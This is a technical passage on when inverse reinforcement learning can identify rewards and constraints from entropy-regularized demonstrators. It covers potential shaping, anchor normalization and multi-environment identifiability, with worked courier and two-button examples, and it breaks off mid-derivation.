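# Identifying rewards and constraints from entropy-regularized demonstrators

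## Demonstrators, rewards and constraints

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior. The reward function is a numerical score on situations and actions that would explain the choices of a person, an animal or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, such as driving, the reward is hard to write down but the behavior is easy to show.

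Economists have long worked on almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures, and two of its examples show why people infer rewards. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners value under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then computed how the same people would behave under other tax rates, for which there was little historical data. A record of the owners' habits would not have been enough, because habits formed under one tax may change under another. Barnes and colleagues fitted travelers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend better routes.

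Behavior also reflects rules. A courier who never drives down a certain street may dislike it, or the town may have closed it to vans. An observer who confuses the two explanations will predict the wrong route when the street reopens.

### Why a perfect demonstrator reveals little

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the courier, the junctions of a road network), a set of actions (the roads out of each junction), transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value Q(s,a) of an action is the expected total discounted reward from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. In every state, an optimal agent takes an action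 with the highest value.

Suppose the courier is optimal and takes the ring road every morning. The observer learns that the ring road is at least as good as the alternatives. The courier would behave the same way whether it were better by a minute or by an hour, and it may be no better at all. If the reward is the same constant everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation that the problem is ill-posed to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. They add a less trivial solution, which gives a positive reward for whichever action the demonstrator takes and zero for any other. If the positive reward is the same in every state, the demonstrator's behavior is optimal because it collects the maximum at every step.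 But this reward doesn't explain the behavior, since anyone could construct one like it for any other behavior.

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and called its size the key issue. They proposed a heuristic for choosing among these rewards, which is to pick the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Linear programming can find this reward efficiently, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the analyst, and nothing in the courier's driving supports it. Kim and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that machine learning researchers still cited the constant reward as a reason to call the problem ill-posed, and that there was little work on when a reward is identifiable.

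### A demonstrator who errs in proportion

A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse action reveals more, provided the lapses follow a pattern. The pattern that most of the theory assumes is that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. An entropy-regularized demonstrator maximizes expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is zero when one action is certain and reaches log n when n actions are equally likely. The weight β is the temperature.

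To see what such a demonstrator does, fix a state and suppose the values Q(s,a) are already in hand. The demonstrator picks probabilities p(a) to maximize Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − β Σ p(a) log p(a). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, and this forces Q(s,a) − β log p(a) to be the same number for every action. That number is the soft value V(s), the expected future reward plus entropy bonus from the state. Rearranging gives the policy, and the requirement that probabilities add to one gives V:

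π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β )

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a) / β )

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The last two lines form the soft Bellman equation. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by a smoothed maximum, which lies between the highest Q and the highest Q plus β log n. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for β = 1 that the equation has exactly one solution, so each reward leads to exactly one policy, without the ambiguity that ties cause in the optimal case.

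Take a junction with two roads, one worth 0 and one worth 2, at β = 1. The exponentials are 1 and 7.39, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. Holding the two values fixed and changing the temperature gives this:

| β | Probability of the road worth 0 | Probability of the road worth 2 | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 2.01 |
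| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.599 | 4.57 |
| 50 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 35.7 |

As β goes to 0 the courier becomes optimal and the worse road vanishes from the record. As β grows the choice approaches a coin toss, and most of V is entropy bonus. (In a longer problem the Q values would move too, since they contain future bonuses.)

An observer can calculate the gap between the two roads from how often the courier takes each one. At β = 1, frequencies of 0.881 and 0.119 give a gap of β log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2. An optimal courier's choices would reveal only the sign of the gap. The frequencies depend on the ratio of the gap to β, so a gap of 4 at β = 2 would produce the same frequencies. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the temperature as known. Even then, the gap is hard to estimate at either end of the table. At β = 0.25 the courier takes the worse road on about three mornings in ten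 thousand, and at β = 50 an observer would need about ten thousand mornings to distinguish the courier from a fair coin.

The economists Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. Economists derive the same formulas from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent is fully optimal but each option carries a random taste shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, the choice probabilities are identical to those of an entropy-regularized agent. Kang proves this equivalence and concludes that observers cannot distinguish the two agents by any record of states and actions. The entropy bonus can therefore represent unseen influences on the agent's choices, without assuming that the agent has a taste for randomness.

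Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify entropy regularization by the demonstrator's limited ability. A traveler who might miss a connection may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster plan is so sensitive to mistakes. The formula captures this preference only in relative terms. A state with several nearly equal actions earns a bonus of up to β log n, while a state with a single good action earns almost none, but no state is worth less than its best action.

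### Three models that look alike

Papers in this area often call the demonstrator "noisily rational" or "maximum entropy", and these labels cover at least three different models. The models make the same predictions about an isolated choice but different predictions about sequences of choices.

The model just defined is called the causal-entropy model because the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows at that step. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also chooses with probability proportional to an exponential of value, but uses the ordinary optimal values instead of the soft ones. It evaluates each road as if it will drive optimally from the next junction on, even though its later choices will also be random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the trajectory model, which assigns probabilities to whole paths rather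 than individual choices. Each path's probability is proportional to exp(total reward), which amounts to a temperature of 1.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Two roads leave A. One is route 3, and the other forks into routes 1 and 2. In the trajectory model, each route has probability 1/3. The Boltzmann-rational driver chooses evenly between the two roads at A and again at the fork, so routes 1 and 2 each have probability 1/4 and route 3 has probability 1/2. On the return trip from B, the probabilities change even though the roads are the same. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect, because policies with equal reward can have unequal probabilities and the best policy need not be the most probable.

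The causal-entropy driver chooses routes with the same probabilities as the trajectory model here. The fork's soft value is higher by β log 2, so the driver is twice as likely to take the road leading to it, and each route again has probability 1/3. This holds exactly only without discounting. With γ = 0.9 and equal discounted totals, discounting reduces the fork's bonus, and the probability of route 3 rises to about 0.35. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two models match whenever every action has only one possible outcome. Under discounting, the match holds for an adjusted likelihood that gives later choices less weight, and ordinary path probabilities match only at γ = 1.

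The trajectory model can favor bad gambles when the environment is random. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut has an expected return near −50. But the model weights each path by its reward and its chance of occurring, so the risk only halves the weight of the successful shortcut, which is equivalent to subtracting log 2 from its reward. For a small enough discount factor, the model favors the shortcut, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome. Ziebart and colleagues had presented the formula for random environments as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behavior, which is far from true in this example.

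In their own application, they modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments in which every turn leads to the intended segment, and fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers. On 7,403 test trips, the trajectory model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3 percent for the Boltzmann-rational model, a small but statistically significant difference. Because outcomes were certain and rewards added up along the route, this result supports the causal-entropy model about as much as the trajectory model.

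### Rules, budgets and penalties

In the earlier example of a junction with two roads, the road worth 2 is now a shortcut past a school. With no constraint and β = 1, the courier takes it on 88 percent of mornings.

The town might close the street to vans. This would be a hard constraint, a rule that certain states or actions must never occur. The courier would then always take the main road, however much faster the shortcut was.

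The courier's employer might instead tolerate the shortcut but limit its use. A budget constraint assigns a cost c(s,a) to actions, here 1 for each trip past the school, and requires the expected discounted total E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] to stay at or below a budget b. The constraint is active when the courier's expected total equals b. If the courier would have stayed under the budget anyway, the constraint is inactive and does not affect the behavior. The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, and the budget caps a weighted sum of these shares.

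The town might instead charge a toll, or the courier might hate driving past children. Both are penalties, finite negative terms in the reward. A penalty of 4 turns the shortcut's advantage of 2 into a disadvantage of 2, and the courier takes it on 12 percent of mornings instead of 88 percent. A penalty of 10 reduces that to about 3 mornings in 10,000. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, because an entropy-regularized demonstrator gives every available action some probability. A penalty can, however, reproduce the behavior caused by a budget. The penalty per unit of cost that does so is the multiplier, ξ.

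### What unlimited data would settle

If an observer counts 88 choices of one road and 12 of the other over a hundred mornings, the estimated gap between their rewards is about 2, with a standard error of about 0.3. Ten thousand mornings would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. More data reduces this estimation error, but it cannot show whether the two roads are worth 0 and 2 or 5 and 7, because both pairs predict the same frequencies at this junction. The individual rewards are therefore not identifiable from these choices, meaning that an observer could not determine them even with perfect knowledge of the behavior here.

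Cao and colleagues explicitly separate estimating the policy from inferring the reward. If every state keeps recurring, an observer who counts how often each action follows each state will converge on the true policy. The inverse problem is to find which rewards could have produced that policy, given the exact policy and the exact transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust treat the environment and the demonstrator model as together defining a function from rewards to policies, and the reward is identifiable if that function has an inverse.

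A demonstrator model usually can't be fully inverted, so behavior identifies the reward only partially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a demonstrator model as determining the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same policy exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. At the courier's junction, treated as a single choice, the set consists of adding the same constant to the rewards of both roads. In a sequential environment, the set is larger and includes potential shaping, which adds η(s) − γ·E[η(s′)] to the reward for any function η of the state. Explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same behavior in the observed environment. The term also covers pairs such as "a rule forbids it" and "a penalty discourages it".

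### How absence becomes evidence

Rules are hard to learn from demonstrators who obey them, because their demonstrations contain only permitted actions. An action may be missing because a rule forbids it or because it was a poor choice.

If the demonstrator is optimal and the reward is known, we can infer a constraint from a missing action only if that action would have been better than the one taken. If the courier ignores a road worth more than the road taken, the better road must be closed. An optimal driver would never take a road worth less, so its absence from the demonstrations doesn't show whether it is open or closed.

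The entropy-regularized model extends the inference to inferior actions because it predicts how often each should appear if permitted. If the road worth 0 is open, the demonstrator should take it on 12 percent of mornings. The probability of not seeing it in 20 mornings is then about 0.08, so its absence is weak evidence of a closure. Over 50 mornings the probability is under 0.002. Constraint inference, which means recovering unknown constraints from demonstrations, relies on such comparisons. They provide little evidence about very bad actions, which are rare even when permitted. A road 8 units worse than its rival should appear about once in 3,000 mornings, so an observer would need roughly 9,000 mornings before the probability of never seeing it fell to 5 percent.

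All these figures depend on the demonstrator model and the reward. Suppose that route 1 goes unused for 20 trips in the example of three equal routes. Under the causal-entropy model without discounting, route 1 would carry a third of the traffic if it were open, and the probability of it going unused for 20 trips would be 0.0003. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, it would carry a quarter of the traffic, and the probability would be about ten times higher, at 0.003. An observer who does not know the courier's reward can always suppose that an unused route carries a penalty large enough to explain its absence from the record so far.

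## What one environment reveals about the reward

Many different rewards fit an entropy-regularized demonstrator's policy, even if an observer knows the exact policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature. Cao and colleagues describe all of these rewards with one formula.

### One reward for every value function

The formula is a rearrangement of the soft Bellman equation. Since β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], solving for the reward gives

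r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the next states s′ that can follow action a in state s. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. So any reward that explains the policy must have this form for some soft value function.

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues is the converse. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability (log 0 would be minus infinity) and any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. That reward is the one above with v in place of V. An observer could therefore choose the demonstrator's value for each state at random, and some reward would fit both those values and the behavior.

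To prove this, define r by the formula, using the chosen v, and let V be the soft value function that this reward actually produces. We need to show that V equals v. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/β. Substituting r into the soft Bellman equation leaves

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γ E[g(s′)] )

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exponentials on the right is at least the exponential of the average exponent. That average exponent is γ times a weighted average of g over next states, so it is at least γ g_min. At the state where g is smallest, this gives g_min ≥ γ g_min, and because γ is below 1, g_min cannot be negative.

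At the state where g is largest, each term exp(γ E[g(s′)]) is at most E[exp(γ g(s′))] by Jensen's inequality, and therefore at most exp(γ g_max). So g_max ≤ γ g_max, and g_max cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero in every state, V equals v, and the soft-optimal policy is π.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The k probabilities in each state add to one, so the policy provides only n(k−1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. In a road network with 1,000 junctions and three roads out of each, the observer has only 2,000 independent numbers to determine 3,000 rewards.

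One of the n free numbers has no effect on behavior in any environment, because adding a constant to v just adds a constant to every reward. The other n − 1 can greatly change behavior in other environments.

If two rewards fit the same policy with value functions v₁ and v₂, their difference is η(s) − γ E[η(s′)], where η = v₁ − v₂. This difference is a potential-shaping term, so the policy in a single environment identifies the reward only up to potential shaping.

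Setting v to zero gives the simplest member of the family, r(s,a) = β log π(a|s). Under this reward every state has the same value, so the demonstrator gains nothing by planning ahead. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any observed behavior perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, searching over rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations. The resulting reward only restates the demonstrator's action probabilities in another form. The paper also extends the identifiability results from finite to continuous sets of states and actions, so the problem does not come from assuming that these sets are finite.

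### Two agents and two buttons

A small example shows how different the fitting rewards can be. A machine has two states, A and B, and two buttons, "go to A" and "go to B". Each button works as labeled from either state. The discount factor is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. Two agents use identical copies of the machine:

- The place agent earns 1 for every step that it begins in B, whichever button it presses.
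- The button agent earns 0.5 for every press of "go to B", wherever it is.

For the place agent, the soft value of B is exactly 1 higher than that of A, because both states have the same two buttons, which lead to the same two places. Pressing "go to B" brings that extra 1 a step later, discounted to 0.5, so its Q value is 0.5 higher than the other button's. The agent therefore presses it with probability e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62 in either state. The soft value of A solves V(A) = 0.5 V(A) + log(1 + e^0.5), so V(A) ≈ 1.95 and V(B) ≈ 2.95.

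For the button agent, both states are worth about 1.95, so the next state makes no difference to its future return. Pressing "go to B" earns 0.5 immediately, so the gap in Q is again 0.5 and the probability of pressing it is again 0.62.

| State | Button | Probability | Place agent's reward | Button agent's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to A | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | go to B | 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
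| B | go to A | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | go to B | 0.62 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is potential shaping with η = 0 at A and η = 1 at B. Pressing "go to B" in B, for example, gives a shaping term of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both agents spend 62 percent of their time in B, and an observer cannot distinguish them by their states and presses, however long the record.

Now an engineer swaps the wires, so that "go to B" leads to A and "go to A" leads to B, and both agents know it. The place agent switches to pressing "go to A" 62 percent of the time, so it still spends 62 percent of its time in B. The button agent keeps pressing "go to B" 62 percent of the time, so its share of time in B falls to 38 percent. An observer who had attributed the button agent's reward to the place agent would have predicted the right press rates before the swap, but would now predict the wrong favorite button. The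 observer could discover the mistake from presses recorded after the swap.

### What the policy fixes

As at the courier's junction, the log-odds between two actions in a state give the gap in their Q values:

β log( π(a|s) / π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

There are n(k−1) independent gaps of this kind. But each gap is the sum of a difference in immediate reward and a difference in discounted future value, and the policy reveals only the sum. The gap of 0.5 comes entirely from future value for the place agent and entirely from immediate reward for the button agent. Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

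The observer can still compare longer plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that potential shaping changes the expected return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The difference in return between two policies that start in the same state is therefore the same for every reward that fits. Starting from A, always pressing "go to B" gives a return 1 higher than always pressing "go to A", for either agent. Any of the fitting rewards can be used to compute the best policy for the observed environment.

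The two agents differ, however, in how they compare starting states. The place agent would give up up to 1 unit of reward to start in B instead of A, while the button agent would give up nothing. Using an inferred reward to judge in which circumstances a person is better off requires this comparison, which depends entirely on the free choice of v.

Some predictions about changed conditions are also the same under both rewards. Suppose the owner of the original machine charges 0.5 for each press of "go to B". Subtracting the same fee from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so they still differ by potential shaping and still produce the same policy. Both agents now press each button half the time. This holds for any known addition to the reward, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay fixed. It fails if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.9, the place agent would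 press "go to B" 71 percent of the time and the button agent still 62 percent. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) for the more general finding that important classes of predictions are robust to the ambiguity in the reward, but others are not.

### Shaping in every environment and shaping in one

Potential shaping entered machine learning for a different purpose, to let designers add intermediate rewards that guide a learning system without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding η(s) − γη(s′) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. This seems to conflict with the buttons example, where two rewards that differ by shaping lead to different behavior once the wires are crossed.

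The two results are consistent because Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the state that actually comes next. Suppose a third agent has the button agent's reward plus this kind of shaping. It earns 0.5 for pressing "go to B", earns 1 for each step that begins in B, and loses 0.5 for each step that ends in B. On the original machine, pressing "go to B" always ends in B, so the first and last amounts cancel and the agent earns exactly what the place agent earns. After the swap, they no longer cancel. The shaping term now depends on where the new wiring sends the agent, so the third agent still behaves like the button agent.

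The place agent's reward, by contrast, equals the button agent's reward plus shaping averaged over the old transitions, and those averages don't change when the wiring does. So Ng, Harada and Russell found changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policy in every environment, while Cao and colleagues found all the changes that can't be detected from the demonstrator's policy in a single environment. Cao and colleagues also point out that shaping does not cover all the rewards that give an optimal demonstrator the same policy in a fixed environment, although it does with entropy regularization.

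Skalse and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. On the original machine, the rewards of the place agent and the third agent differ only for transitions that never happen, such as pressing "go to B" and ending in A. More generally, any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state leaves behavior the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution. They prove that the policy of an entropy-regularized or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

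The proof for the entropy-regularized demonstrator relies on the fact that the only way to change Q and leave all the choice probabilities unchanged is to add the same number to the Q-values of every action in a state. Every such shift corresponds to shaping. The proof for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator relies on the fact that the most probable action in each state must be optimal, so the observer learns an optimal policy and can work out how far every other action falls short of it.

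An optimal demonstrator leaves much more open, even if it takes every optimal action some of the time. In terms of the expected reward for each state and action, the rewards that fit all have the form v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] plus a term that depends on the demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | Term to add for each action |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Zero for optimal actions, any negative number for the others |
| Boltzmann-rational | β times the log of the action's probability divided by the highest probability in that state |
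| Entropy-regularized | β times the log of the action's probability |

The function v is free in every row, so the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized cases both leave n numbers free, but they do not always allow the same rewards. They do for the two buttons, because the highest probability is 0.62 in both states and the two terms differ only by a constant. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, without discounting, an entropy-regularized driver takes the road to the fork twice as often as route 3. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the routes through the fork were better than route 3 by β log 2.

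Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward is transferred to an environment where an action's transition probabilities are different, redistribution alone can give that action any expected reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and its true reward is 1 either way. A reward of −12.75 for the first state and 14.75 for the second has the same average. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the true expected reward is still 1, but the alternative reward now averages −10. The same construction works in general because two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent, so we can always solve for a reward that has the correct average under the old distribution and any average we choose under the new one.

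This strong result disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the reward then can't be redistributed across next states, though potential shaping is still possible. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues suggest that random transitions usually restrict the shaping available in this case. That is true of shaping that depends on the actual next state, but an observer can always average the shaping term over next states, so there are still n free numbers when transitions are random.

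Cao and colleagues argue that letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality in a fixed environment, since only the expected reward affects behavior there. Skalse and Abate reply that this dependence reveals important additional structure. The disagreement only matters for transfer to a different environment. A courier who hates traffic jams and a courier who hates a particular road may have the same expected reward for taking that road today, but they will react differently when the town widens it. One way to keep a reward that ignores the next state is to include jams in the description of the state, which requires data on jams.

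All of this assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. If the observer sees only trajectories from certain starting points, Skalse and colleagues find that rewards in states the demonstrator can never reach from those points may also take any value.

### How economists supply the missing numbers

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models. A standard example is Rust's model of a bus operator who decides each period whether to replace an engine. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed how to convert choice probabilities into differences between values, which is the log-odds calculation above. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), as restated by Kang, proved that the probabilities leave one number per state undetermined and that this is essentially the only ambiguity.

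The analyst usually supplies the n missing numbers by choosing one action in each state, the anchor action, and treating its payoff as known. In the bus model, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the analyst enters the cost of a new engine instead of estimating it.

Kang's proof that this works doubles as a recipe. Write a₀ for the anchor action. Its Q value is V(s) + β log π(a₀|s), by the policy formula, and also r(s,a₀) + γ E[V(s′)], by the Bellman equation. Setting the two equal gives

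V(s) = r(s,a₀) − β log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation now assumes action a₀. Kang sets the anchor payoff to zero, but any known payoff works in the same way. Everything except V is known, the equation is linear, and it has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. With V in hand, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose an analyst studies the original two-button machine and assumes that pressing "go to A" has reward 0 in both states. Since −log 0.38 ≈ 0.97, the equation gives V(A) = 0.97 + 0.5 V(A) ≈ 1.95 and V(B) = 0.97 + 0.5 × 1.95 ≈ 1.95. The recovered reward for "go to B" is then 0.5 in both states. These are the button agent's rewards, so the analyst is correct if the demonstrator is the button agent.

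But if the demonstrator is the place agent, the assumption is wrong in one state, because pressing "go to A" while in B earns 1. The analyst still recovers the button agent's reward, and can't detect the mistake from the original data because that reward fits the place agent's presses perfectly. The analyst then predicts that after the swap the demonstrator will press "go to B" 62 percent of the time, when the true figure is 38 percent.

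The size of the damage depends on how the error varies. If the assumed anchor payoff exceeds the true one by δ(s), the recovered reward equals the true reward plus potential shaping with

η(s) = δ(s) + γ E[η(s′)]

where the expectation again assumes the anchor action. So η is the discounted total of the errors that the demonstrator would accumulate by taking the anchor action forever. If the error is the same in every state, η is constant, every recovered reward is off by the same amount, and predictions of behavior are unaffected. Errors that vary from state to state can do harm. An analyst of the bus data could get the price of a new engine wrong by the same amount at every mileage and still predict replacements correctly under new conditions. Overlooking the fact that a worn engine fetches less as scrap would be more serious.

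This helps resolve an apparent disagreement between Kang, who calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", and Rawat and Rust, who call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the assumption rules out no behavior. Every policy with positive probabilities fits some reward with the assumed anchor payoffs, so behavior in the observed environment can never contradict the assumption. Rawat and Rust are concerned with predictions for a new environment, which can be wrong if an assumed payoff is wrong. Economists usually want a reward for such predictions, so Rawat and Rust's warning seems more important than Kang's point.

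An anchor has to be justified from outside the data. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialized fiction in paid episodes and can stop at any point. Lee and colleagues set the payoff of stopping to zero and assume no payoffs after it. This is more plausible than fixing the payoff of reading a chapter, because someone who has left the story no longer pays for it or enjoys it. But leaving at a cliffhanger may feel worse than leaving after a dull chapter. In that case, the error in the assumed payoff would vary from state to state, and the model would fit the reading histories just as well.

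## When more environments or a narrower reward class fix the reward

Swapping the wires on the two-button machine exposed a difference between two agents that had behaved identically. Cao and colleagues generalize this by proving that if a demonstrator has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, an observer of both can work out the reward up to a constant. An observer with only one environment can sometimes do as well by narrowing the class of possible rewards, for example to those that depend only on the state.

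### Two policies and one reward

Take two environments with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. Write π, γ and V for the policy, discount factor and soft value function in one, and π̃, γ̃ and Ṽ in the other. Each policy ties the reward to a value function through the formula from the previous section:

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

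r(s,a) = β log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)]

Here Ẽ averages over next states in the second environment. Subtracting one line from the other eliminates the reward:

( V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] ) − ( Ṽ(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)] ) = β log( π̃(a|s) / π(a|s) )

The observer knows the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state in the two environments.

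Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Both sides are potential-shaping terms. The definition therefore requires that no shaping term, apart from a constant, is undetectable in both environments.

Their Theorem 2 states that in a value-distinguishing pair, the two policies either determine the shared reward up to a constant or fit no shared reward. To prove this, suppose two rewards each fit both policies. Each reward has its own pair of value functions that solves the linear equations. Let w be the difference between the two candidates for V, and w̃ the difference between the two for Ṽ. The known right-hand sides cancel, so w and w̃ satisfy the equation in the definition, and at least one of them is constant.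 If w equals c everywhere, the two rewards differ by c − γc, the same for every state and action. The argument for w̃ is the same. If the linear equations have no solution, no single reward fits both policies.

The second possibility makes the shared-reward assumption partly testable. Two policies contain 2n(k−1) independent numbers, while a reward has only nk − 1 once we ignore the constant, so a pair of policies picked at random will almost never fit a shared reward.

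### The two buttons again

On the two-button machine, let g be the extra reward for pressing "go to B" instead of "go to A", and let x be the amount by which B is worth more than A. Both agents press each button equally often in either state, and each button leads to the same place from either state, so x is just the extra reward for being in B and does not change with the wiring or the discount factor.

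On the original machine, the log-odds of pressing "go to B" are g + 0.5x, and the observer measures them as 0.5, which gives one equation in two unknowns. After the swap, "go to B" leads to A, so the log-odds become g − 0.5x, and the observer can recover both agents' rewards correctly. The place agent's log-odds are now −0.5, which gives g = 0 and x = 1, while the button agent's are still 0.5, which gives g = 0.5 and x = 0.

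Changing only the discount factor also identifies the reward. At γ = 0.9, the log-odds are g + 0.9x. The observer measures 0.9 for the place agent and 0.5 for the button agent. Solving gives the same two rewards as before.

Sometimes no single reward can explain an agent's behavior in every environment. Suppose an agent presses "go to B" 62 percent of the time in both states before the swap, but afterwards presses it 62 percent of the time in A and 38 percent in B. On this machine, if the reward stays the same and the model holds, the swap must shift the log-odds by the same amount in both states. This agent's log-odds change only in B, so either its reward has changed or it is not the kind of demonstrator the model assumes.

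The method fails if the actions do not affect the transitions in either environment. If the engineer disconnects the buttons and the machine picks the next state with a biased coin, the shaping terms are the same for both buttons, and the nk equations in the definition reduce to n equations in 2n unknowns. For any w, some w̃ solves them. An observer who watches two disconnected machines with different coins learns g from the presses but never learns x, because the agent can do nothing to reach the state it prefers. One disconnected machine is still useful alongside the original. The observer learns g directly from the disconnected machine, where a press affects only the immediate reward, and then learns x from the original.

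Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the exact policy at γ = 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. When they added the policy at γ = 0.25, all six runs from different starting points came close to the true reward, up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

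### Counting independent equations

It is hard to check directly whether a pair of environments is value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a calculation that a computer can do. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I the identity matrix. For each action, write the block

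[ I − γPₐ , I − γ̃P̃ₐ ]

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The resulting matrix has nk rows and 2n columns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy.

For the original and swapped buttons, the matrix is:

| State and button | V(A) | V(B) | Ṽ(A) | Ṽ(B) |
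|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go to A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A, go to B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, go to A | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, go to B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires for two states. With three environments, the matrix has a block of columns for each value function. Half of its rows compare the first environment with the second, and the other half compare the first with the third. The required rank is then 3n − 1. A third environment can therefore help when no two of the three are enough to fix the reward.

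If only the discount factor changes, the condition becomes simpler. The differences between the transition matrices, P₁ − P₂, P₁ − P₃ and so on, stacked on top of one another, must have rank n − 1. In other words, the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same for every action must be constants. To see why this is enough, rearrange the equation in the definition as

w(s) − w̃(s) = E[ γw(s′) − γ̃w̃(s′) ]

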